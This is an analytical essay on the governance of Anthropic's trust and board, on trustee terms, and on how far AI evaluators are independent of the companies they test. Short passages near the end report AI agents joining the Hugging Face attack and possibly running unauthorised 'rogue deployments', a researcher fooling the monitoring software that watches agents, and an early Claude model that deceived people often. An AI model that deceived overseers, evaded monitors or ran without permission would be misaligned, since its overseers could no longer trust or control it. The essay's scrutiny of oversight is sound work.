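The board might not vote on the release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen anything in the prospectus explicitly requiring the company to defer to the board on such a decision. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy left it to the chief executive and one other executive, who had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. The trustees' formal powers don't guarantee them a say either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy.

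Still, Delaware law gives a board authority over the whole business, so a majority of Anthropic's directors could order executives to wait. Suppose someone proposes this and three of the four directors elected by the trust vote for it. The fourth, whom we call Lee, sides with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the remaining director. The proposal fails by four votes to three, and the trustees decide to replace Lee.

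| Stage | Votes to stop the release | Votes against stopping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| The trustees remove Lee | 3 | 3 | The proposal fails, unless a tie-break applies |
| Lee's successor joins the board | 4 | 3 | The board stops the release |

The trust had four trustees and one vacancy at the listing. If they choose directors by majority, the way they choose new trustees, three of them must agree to remove Lee. Neither the founders nor public shareholders can prevent the removal, and the founders' 50.1% doesn't apply to the trust's seats.

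But removing Lee would leave six directors and a tied vote, and a tied proposal normally fails. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, Dario Amodei would decide the matter. The trustees therefore need to have a successor ready before they remove Lee.

The outcome depends on which seat Lee held. For three of the trust's seats, the trustees can simply elect the successor, and the new board stops the release by four votes to three. If Lee held the seat with the extra condition, the nominating committee could refuse the successor and call an employee vote. The successor would presumably take the seat if the employees supported the trustees, but if they supported the committee, the seat would stay empty until the trustees found somebody else.

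Many employees own Anthropic shares and could profit from a successful release, so they have a conflict of interest too. But they also know more about the model than almost anyone outside the company, and some joined because they worry about AI, so it's hard to guess how they would vote. Even if employees backed the trustees, the executives could release the model before the result was known.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can block it |
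|---|---|---|
| Removing a director elected by the trust | The trustees | Nobody outside the trust |
| Filling three of the trust's seats | The trustees | Nobody outside the trust |
| Filling the trust's remaining seat | The trustees | The nominating committee, if employees support it |
| Filling the other three board seats | The founders | Nobody, as long as most founders agree |
| Stopping a release | A majority of the board | The directors in the other three seats, if one trust-elected director joins them |
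| Changing the trust against its will | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Either group, by refusing |

Once the board had stopped the release, the founders could not use their share to reverse the decision, because shareholders don't decide which products a company sells. They could try to win over another director, ask employees to help them change the trust, or threaten to leave. Altman's supporters at OpenAI succeeded by threatening to leave, which no voting right would have prevented.

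Suppliers could add to the pressure. Google has invested in Anthropic, sells it computing power and has promised further financing under certain conditions. If a delayed release reduced revenue, Anthropic might find it harder to meet those conditions. Zinner adds that such rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

The trust's powers are therefore much better suited to choosing a careful board in advance than to stopping a particular model. It would help if executives had to bring any release above a set level of risk to the board, with enough notice for the trustees to replace a director first. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

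### What the trustees have done

The trustees were slow to fill the board seats they controlled. They chose their first director, Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, in May 2024. *TIME* reported that month that they could choose three of five directors by November. They added only one more in the following year, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board in February 2026, when the trust gained the right to fill four of seven seats. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined in April.

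Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority. The majority came within the four-year limit set in 2023, but about 17 months later than the timetable in *TIME* allowed. Anthropic didn't identify Liddell as the trust's choice when he joined. Loops inferred by elimination that he was. Anthropic's statement about the majority supports the inference, because without Liddell the trust would have chosen only three of the seven directors.

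The trust's majority lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps stepped down in May, announcing on LinkedIn that he was leaving after "two exciting years". Loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest but cites no evidence, so this is not established as the reason he left. His departure left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and Dario Amodei could break ties. The seat was still empty on 7 October, more than four months later and six weeks before the listing.

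A slow search may produce better directors, and Anthropic needed people credible to both the public and investors. But the trust has a board majority only if it fills all four of its seats. A better charter would let the trustees appoint a temporary director within days, or take away the chief executive's deciding vote whenever one of their seats is empty.

The trustees are not publicly known to have changed any decision at Anthropic. They may still have influence, since executives may drop plans that they expect the trustees to dislike, and private advice leaves no public trace. But outsiders can't easily distinguish this kind of influence from inaction.

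The trustees wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026), which the company plans to publish every year. The commentary would be more useful if it listed the major decisions on which Anthropic had consulted the trustees, what they advised and whether the company followed the advice. The trustees could delay publishing sensitive entries by a year or two.

### The trustees' independence

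Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The board included Dario and Daniela Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. One trustee was Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei's former colleague and housemate. The others were Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah and Zach Robinson, who all led nonprofits. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in the selection could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

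The objection is somewhat weaker now, because of those five only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains. The trustees now elect their own successors, but Anthropic has described earlier appointments as made in consultation with the company, and the new rules require the trustees to notify the nominating committee in advance. A trustee who wanted to appoint a harsh critic of Anthropic would therefore have to tell Daniela Amodei's committee first, which would give executives time to argue against the appointment, though not a veto.

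Anthropic answers doubts about the trustees' independence mainly by pointing to their finances. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in 2026, the company stressed that trustees are independent of its management and investors and own none of its equity. This is the design's best feature, because four trustees who lose nothing if a release is late can judge the risk more calmly than directors whose wealth depends on the share price.

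Still, people can benefit from a company without owning its shares. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job affected his work as a trustee. But if trustees can move straight into senior posts, others may hesitate to annoy the executives who could hire them. Anthropic could bar trustees from joining the company for two or three years after they leave the trust.

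Trustees' employers are another possible source of conflict. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Both organisations depend on outside funding. Anthropic's founders and its new Public Benefit Fund are about to give away very large sums, and a large grant to either organisation would create a conflict of interest even if the trustee received none of the money. The trust should publish any such grant, and the trustee concerned should step aside from decisions about Anthropic's leaders while the grant is under discussion.

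### Three years of private terms

Anthropic publicly described the trust in 2023 but kept the agreement private until the 2026 filing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that publishing the agreement would do Anthropic little harm unless its terms were weak, so secrecy was a bad sign. It suggested that the company could at least state the size of the supermajority or let an auditor read the agreement and report on it.

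That inference was reasonable but not conclusive, because companies keep many harmless contracts private. The filing then showed that the trust elects four of seven directors and that the founders can't vote on those seats, which answers part of the criticism. But if Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can overrule the trust, the filing also supports the suspicion that the trust doesn't have final authority.

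The timing of the disclosure was poor in any case. On 22 October 2026, four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Researchers, customers and job applicants had spent three years deciding how far to rely on a safeguard they could not inspect. They got the details only when Anthropic wanted to sell shares to the public.

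Anthropic has explained its reasons for the design but has said less in response to criticism. In the filing, it called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and said its provisions for a future without the trust's Class T stock should preserve flexibility. Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters asked about these arrangements.

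### Experience of AI safety

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as a group of people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees at the time of the listing were Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Together they had expertise in most of these fields, but none was known mainly for work on AI safety, whereas Christiano, one of the first trustees, had been a leading AI safety researcher.

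The trustees have chosen Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and Kreps as directors. All four had held senior posts in business or government, but none had made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Anthropic defends the appointments by citing experience in related fields. Daniela Amodei said Narasimhan had spent years getting powerful new technology to people "safely and at scale", and Anthropic noted that he had helped develop and win approval for more than 35 medicines. Amodei praised Stubbs for following evidence even when it contradicted his colleagues. These are good qualities in an overseer. A drug company's chief executive knows what it means to hold back a product because a trial went badly, and a former central banker has made unpopular decisions under pressure.

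However, drug companies have decades of agreed methods for testing medicines, while researchers still disagree about how to tell whether an AI model is safe. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the filing. If Anthropic's own researchers told them that a worrying test result was harmless, they would need considerable technical knowledge, or someone outside the company to ask, to find any flaw in the explanation. The trustees could partly fix this by giving the vacant seat on the trust to an experienced AI safety researcher with no ties to the founders, and by hiring technical staff who don't report to Anthropic's executives.

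## Term limits and rotation

People can stay in a role for longer or shorter than its official term. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and their fellow trustees can reappoint them without limit. When the company listed in November 2026, Neil Buddy Shah had chaired the trust for more than three years, while three other trustees had left within eight months of Anthropic announcing them.

### Terms, limits, staggering and rotation

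A fixed term ends on a set date unless someone renews it, so someone must regularly decide whether a director should stay. This helps when a director has stopped paying attention or has grown too close to management. But whoever decides on renewals gains influence over every director who wants one. A limit on renewals weakens that influence, because directors in their last permitted term can't be reappointed anyway. The limit also stops a founder or a donor's friend from holding the same seat for decades.

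Staggered terms end on different dates, so nobody can replace a whole board at once. Governors of the US Federal Reserve, for example, have 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. Anthropic's directors will also serve staggered terms once the founders' special share is gone. According to KSL, big American companies have mostly switched from staggered terms to electing all directors annually, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders. Staggered terms protect bad boards as well as good ones from hostile newcomers.

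Under rotation, a funder hires grant-making staff for a few years and then replaces them, so no single investigator decides for decades which ideas in a subject deserve money. Rotation also leaves less time for friendships with grantees to form. None of these rules reduces funder concentration, since the donor stays the same.

### Who joined and left Anthropic's trust

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 article introducing the trust, states that the trust had five members. An Anthropic statement, quoted by a commenter under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, gives the reasons for the first two departures.

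| Date | Change | Reason given for leaving | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic names Shah, Bahl, Christiano, Matheny and Robinson | | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | To avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | A job at the US government's AI Safety Institute | 3 |
| June 2025 | Fontaine joins | | 4 |
| January 2026 | Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | Their terms had ended | 3 |
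| July 2026 | Bernanke joins | | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | A job at Anthropic | 3 |
| October 2026 | Stubbs joins | | 4 |

The trust has not had a full set of trustees since December 2023. Anthropic said the trustees would replace Matheny and Christiano "in due course", but nobody joined for 18 months after Matheny left. If the trust had five seats throughout the period from September 2023 to the listing, an average of 1.5 were empty.

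These gaps mattered because the trust had only three members each of the four times a new director was appointed. If an appointment needed only a majority of the serving trustees, two people could have decided each one. The trustees could avoid this by keeping a list of willing candidates and setting a three-month deadline for filling a vacant seat.

Only Bahl and Robinson left because a term ran out. Anthropic (2026) announced that they had "concluded their terms" but did not say whether either had wanted another. Both praised the company's leaders as they left, and nothing suggests a dispute. However, the announcement could have used the same words if colleagues had refused to reappoint a trustee for criticising the company too much. Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating whether each departing trustee had sought reappointment.

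The other three left for reasons largely unrelated to their terms. They arguably had the most experience of AI safety or AI policy of all the trustees. Matheny's think tank had a large AI programme, and Cuéllar had helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models. Governments, think tanks and AI companies want to hire people with this experience, and such jobs can create a conflict of interest with a seat on Anthropic's trust. According to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026), Cuéllar now reports to Daniela Amodei, one of the executives whom the trust's directors oversee.

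Rapid turnover also leaves trustees little time to learn about the company. In an early version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised the trust a quarterly report on how it was carrying out the policy. Christiano would probably have seen only two of these reports before leaving. Anthropic's executives have been there since 2021, so a new trustee has to rely on them for much of the company's history.

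### Independent or easy to replace?

The lawyers who designed the trust wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that one-year terms were meant to ensure that trustees "are frequently reevaluated by their peers". They presented this as accountability to balance the trustees' independence. If the trustees' duty to consult the company about appointments also covers reappointments, executives can comment every year on each trustee who is supposed to check them.

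Executives have no vote on renewals, and a trustee who loses a seat gives up no shares and probably little income. Trustees therefore face much less pressure than an employee would. But they may value their access to Anthropic and believe they can do more good by staying. A trustee who wants to remove a director might wait until after their own renewal, and by then a risky model could be on sale.

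Short terms have advantages. Busy people are more willing to commit to one year than to six, and colleagues can let an absent or conflicted trustee's term expire instead of dismissing them publicly. That flexibility was probably worth having in 2023, when the trust was an experiment with little power. It's harder to justify now that the trust elects most of the board of a listed company.

Evidence from American politics suggests that people act more freely when they can't be reappointed. Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, surveyed legislators in all 50 states and found that those subject to term limits paid less attention to the demands of their own districts and more to other concerns. That may be a drawback in a democracy, but it could suit Anthropic's trustees, who are supposed to resist pressure from the people closest to them. The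 survey also found that term limits strengthened governors and officials at the legislature's expense, and the equivalent at Anthropic would be more power for executives.

On balance, Anthropic's annual terms make trustees easier to replace and do little for their independence, which comes mainly from owning no equity. According to Zinner, the final prospectus confirms that trustees can renew their terms indefinitely. A single five-year term would be safer, with one of the five seats opening each year and removal only for stated reasons such as neglect or an unresolved conflict of interest. This would keep a mediocre trustee in place for longer and wouldn't stop people leaving early for other jobs, but it would protect trustees who wanted to stay and object.

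### Founders who stay

American charity law sets no general limit on how long directors can serve. Unless the bylaws forbid it, a small board can keep re-electing itself for decades. BoardSource, an American organisation that advises nonprofit boards, has found in surveys of charities in general that most responding boards have term limits, commonly two terms of three years each. The boards that answer such surveys are probably better run than average. Britain's voluntary Charity Governance Code has advised charities to be especially rigorous when reviewing the reappointment of a trustee who has served nine years.

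Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety organisations with term limits, but several founders have stayed well beyond nine years. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and became chair of its board in 2023. Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and was still on its board a decade later. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz have run Good Ventures since 2011.

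A term limit would achieve almost nothing at Good Ventures, because donors who lost their seats could give their money elsewhere. It could do more at a research nonprofit, where a founder who has to leave the board can stay as an employee or adviser. The organisation then keeps the founder's knowledge while other people judge their work. This works only if the new directors are willing to disagree with the founder, who may have recruited all of them.

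An outsider can check much of this without the organisation's help. American charities list their directors on every annual tax return, so a few years of returns are enough to calculate how long each has served. They must also show their application for tax exemption to anyone who asks, and it usually includes the original bylaws. Later amendments may be harder to get, but a donor making a large grant could ask for the current version.

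### Rotating grantmakers

The best-known rotating grantmakers are outside AI safety. They are the programme managers at DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, who typically stay three to five years. They come from universities, companies or other parts of government, design a research programme and choose who carries it out. Their successors can drop a weak programme without embarrassment because they did not start it. However, a good project may lose its only champion when its manager leaves.

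Rotation prevents one person from becoming entrenched, but it creates conflicts of interest that need their own rules. The US National Science Foundation has long borrowed academics for up to four years to work alongside its permanent staff. They bring recent knowledge of their subject, but most expect to return to a university and apply for grants again. The foundation therefore bars them from handling proposals from their home university. For a year after they leave, someone else must deal with the foundation on their behalf about their own proposals.

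The evidence from these two agencies does not prove that rotation produces better research. DARPA's managers also have large budgets and unusual freedom, which could explain the agency's results, and no randomised experiment has compared rotating managers with permanent ones there.

Strict rotation would cause problems for AI safety funders. Coefficient Giving ran its technical safety grants with three investigators in 2025, so losing one would have removed a third of that team's capacity. The permanent leaders and lawyers would also have gained influence over inexperienced replacements. An investigator who must leave in three years will need another job, which may well be at an AI company. Academics on leave have a post to return to, so they have less reason to please a future employer and would be good candidates for temporary grantmaking jobs.

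A less disruptive option is to rotate grantees among investigators. US law already requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over to a colleague after five years, even if the accounting firm stays the same. A funder could likewise assign each large grantee a new investigator at every second renewal, and let the previous one write a memo but not take part in the decision. The funder would keep its experts, while grantees would have to convince someone new. This requires at least two staff members who understand the subject, so a funder with only one has good reason to hire another.

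The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses its recommenders for each round, so it can change them without dismissing anyone. Applicants rejected by one group therefore have a chance to persuade another.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

Term limits are based on the assumption that new people bring new ideas once a dominant figure steps aside. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a similar idea in the life sciences. They identified about 13,000 elite American researchers, 452 of whom had died while still active. They compared those 452 researchers' narrow subfields with similar subfields whose stars were still alive, before and after each death.

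After a star died, the star's former collaborators published much less in the star's subfields. Researchers who had never worked with the star published about 8% more on average, and within roughly five years this increase had made up for the collaborators' decline. The outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and they drew on different earlier work. This suggests that outsiders had useful ideas but had been reluctant to pursue them in the star's subfields.

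Few of the star scientists were editing journals or sitting on government grant panels when they died, so they had seldom used an official position to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have stayed away mainly because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure. Fewer outsiders entered a field after a star's death if the star's close collaborators still controlled its funding or journals.

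This counts against term limits, which remove people from office but leave their reputation and friends in place. However, AI safety has few funders, whereas researchers in the life sciences can apply to a large public one. Official positions may therefore matter more in AI safety than they did for the biologists. Removing someone from a grantmaking post might then have a larger effect, but the study can't establish whether it would.

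Losing a leading expert also does harm. An earlier paper, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010), found that after 112 star scientists died unexpectedly, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Term limits should do much less harm than this, because a director who leaves a board can still give advice, provided that the organisation keeps asking for it.

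People in AI safety can also keep influence after they leave office. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund plans to send much of its remaining money through a former manager's platform. Christiano left Anthropic's trust after about seven months, so no plausible term limit there would have affected his later posts in government and at OpenAI.

Organisations that want new voices therefore have to consider the roles candidates hold elsewhere. They could list every funder, company and government body that each candidate already advises and, when two candidates are equally good, prefer the one with fewer such roles. For some technical posts there may be no equally good alternative, and a board would then do better to appoint the well-connected expert and fill its next seat with someone from outside that expert's circle.

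## Keeping evaluators independent of the companies they test

Few directors or trustees can judge for themselves whether an AI model is safe. They can ask an evaluator, but the evaluator can't start work until the company gives it access. Evaluators also often recruit from the same small group of experts as the company. An evaluator that depends too heavily on the company may study the wrong questions or soften its conclusions, even if nobody asks it to.

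### Where the dependence comes from

A fee is the most obvious source of company influence over an evaluator, because a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. Free computing power has a similar effect. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

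Access to models and records is harder to replace than money. In an unusually frank footnote, the same report's investigators acknowledged that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

Confidentiality rules also limit what evaluators can say. Under the policy that METR (2026) published in part, staff may not comment on companies based on private information. Outside official communications, they should also avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to a certain ability. This prevents leaks, since a confident denial can also reveal private information. But an employee who thinks an official METR report is too mild can say very little in public.

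Evaluators' staff may also hope to work for the companies they test. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR competes directly with AI companies for talent while pay at those companies is "skyrocketing". US law bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year, but no such law covers AI evaluators.

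Finally, an evaluator may rely on donors who own shares in the companies it tests. Such a donor can influence an evaluator that has never taken money from a developer.

### Four evaluators' policies

METR publishes a list of its funders and a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, described its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, lists its donors and clients in *Funders*. The UK AI Security Institute explained in 2024 how it would test models.

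| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, plus a small contract with the EU's AI Office | Generally the organisation that commissions the work, at market rates | Mainly donors, plus companies and governments | British taxpayers |
| Who controls access to private models | The companies, which also give free computing | The companies | The companies | The companies, by voluntary agreement |
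| Who can hold back findings | Companies can redact private information, and METR can disclose that they did | In its OpenAI project, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Epoch AI looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners | The institute publishes selected results and withholds proprietary or sensitive ones |
| Personal and financial stakes | No donations from staff of leading AI companies; reports disclose any remaining conflicts | Staff with a financial interest in a company don't evaluate it | The organisation owns some AI and chip shares | Civil service rules cover officials' interests and their next jobs |

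METR refuses fees from the companies it evaluates, while Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should imitate established auditing industries. Apollo does not accept fees that depend on the results, or separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. METR's policy seems safer as long as companies choose their own evaluators, because even a flat fee gives the evaluator a reason to want the next contract. A fee would do much less harm if somebody else chose the evaluator.

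METR has become stricter about donations. Barnes wrote in her earlier post that METR would accept gifts from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now accepts no donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of leading AI companies. This rule probably costs METR a lot of money, since many of those employees have recently become rich.

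Epoch AI ranks AI models, so it is odd that it owns shares in companies it tests. Epoch says the shares are part of a diversified portfolio, and that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. If it instead held an index fund that excluded those companies, most of the conflict would disappear.

The UK institute doesn't need donors or fees, but it belongs to the government department that tries to attract AI companies' investment to Britain. Ministers could therefore have reasons to dislike a damaging report. The institute also funds METR, so their opinions aren't fully independent of each other.

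### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned these problems and could see most of the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

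More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the LessWrong forum post that drew attention to the arrangement, they signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email the problems or put them in shared online editors. Many assumed that this secrecy kept the problems away from all AI companies. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not which one.

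Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch AI didn't disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had seen the answers until January 2025, after the LessWrong post.

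The contract was part of the problem, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the sponsorship publicly. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement, so OpenAI, whose models were being tested, decided when the public would learn that it had paid for the test. But the contract didn't stop Epoch AI from telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI failed to do so. Tamay Besiroglu, replying for Epoch AI, called this a mistake and wrote that transparency towards contributors should have been "a non-negotiable part of our agreement".

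Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Commenters urged him to get this in writing. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, since nobody outside OpenAI could check it. Another objection was that a company can benefit without training on the problems, by testing dozens of experimental models on them and keeping whichever changes raise the score.

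The best protection is a holdout set, a group of problems whose solutions the company has never seen. Besiroglu's reply implied that Epoch AI already had one, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that the team was still developing it. He said they could not yet vouch for OpenAI's score, though he personally believed it. Under the final plan, OpenAI would receive the statements of 50 problems but not their solutions.

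When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and scored it at about 10%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's 25% was false, because the public version used less computing power than the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the set of problems had changed. There is also no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise about training. But for four months the public had to rely on OpenAI's word for a record score on problems that OpenAI had funded and owned.

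Epoch AI has largely kept its promise to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. Its data now come with a notice of OpenAI's funding and exclusive access to part of the FrontierMath benchmark. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) reproduces this notice. Epoch AI's funding page lists later work for OpenAI, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reported that corrections raised scores but left the models' ranking broadly unchanged. An audit biased towards OpenAI would probably have moved its models up the ranking.

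These changes dealt with the secrecy, but OpenAI still has access that its competitors lack, so readers should look for scores on the holdout problems.

### Do Anthropic's evaluators depend on people tied to Anthropic?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators, such as METR, access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. The evidence for some of the alleged ties is much stronger than for others.

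| Alleged tie | Evidence |
|---|---|
| METR's staff have friends at AI companies | METR itself disclosed "strong social ties" and offices in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff |
| METR relies on free computing | METR confirms that it makes "significant" use of it |
| Coefficient Giving paid for METR's beginnings | METR's announcements confirm that it grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded |
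| Coefficient Giving still pays, through RAND | Gyges reports $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funds, but admits he can't prove that it was meant for METR |
| Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, pays METR | METR names his Survival and Flourishing Fund as a supporter |

Money is the weakest part of the case against METR. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Tallinn's fund recommended $548,000 for it in 2025, less than 1% of that sum. Even if the $71 million included the whole RAND grant, that grant made up only about 14%. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also found no evidence that Holden Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had directly influenced grants by Coefficient Giving, his former employer.

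Friendships and access are a stronger reason for concern. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR responds by reducing such conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. But a general statement that "some" staff have friends at AI companies is too vague, because readers need to know whether the people who wrote a particular report have close ties to the company they assessed.

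Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators need expertise as well as independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Using several evaluators is sensible, but some of these have business ties that METR lacks. Accenture has a large partnership with Anthropic to bring its models to corporate customers. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest shareholders, have also invested in Hugging Face.

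The argument about shared donors fits two other evaluators, Epoch AI and SaferAI, much better than it fits METR. Epoch AI's funding page lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts. About $48 million of that, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor invested in Anthropic in 2021. SaferAI's main funder is Tallinn. Neither tie proves bias, but losing its main funder would threaten either organisation far more than losing Tallinn's money would threaten METR.

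### Findings that companies would rather not have read

SaferAI cut Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, and later to the equivalent of 1.7, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Anthropic still ranked first among the companies SaferAI rated, so the cuts don't rule out favouritism, but a rater who wanted to please Tallinn would be very unlikely to have made them.

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic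 and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled software that watches for misbehaving agents. A summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says companies could decide which private evidence METR published but "had no editorial control".

The Hugging Face report was also unflattering to OpenAI. It said that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Fortune (2026) noted that METR and Redwood's analysis was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own.

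In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived people so often. Anthropic published that advice in its report on the model and described how it had changed the final version.

These examples show that evaluators are willing to embarrass companies, but the public would not know about any report that a company had suppressed. In none of the examples did an evaluator conclude that a company should cancel the release of a finished model, which would be the most expensive finding for the company.

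### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The paper proposes embedding evaluators inside the company, where they can look at training, monitoring and internal use.

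Evaluators embedded in a company get much better information but also become more dependent on it, since they share offices with the people they assess. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations therefore signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators who have no other significant business with the company and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. They also wanted each company to have several evaluators, with direct contact with its board, protection from retaliation and the same access as senior employees doing similar work. Under their conditions, a company could make redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

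Anthropic began its trial in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes more of the terms. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model design details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

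Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a company can remove from a report without a veto. The assessment examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report describes a right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the narrow categories in Anthropic's announcement. This assessment may have had separate terms, but either way, readers can't judge METR's reasoning without most of its best evidence.

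Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious concern, especially for people who worry about AI risk, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from people who already have a duty to oversee the company. METR could give the full report to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members could then say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

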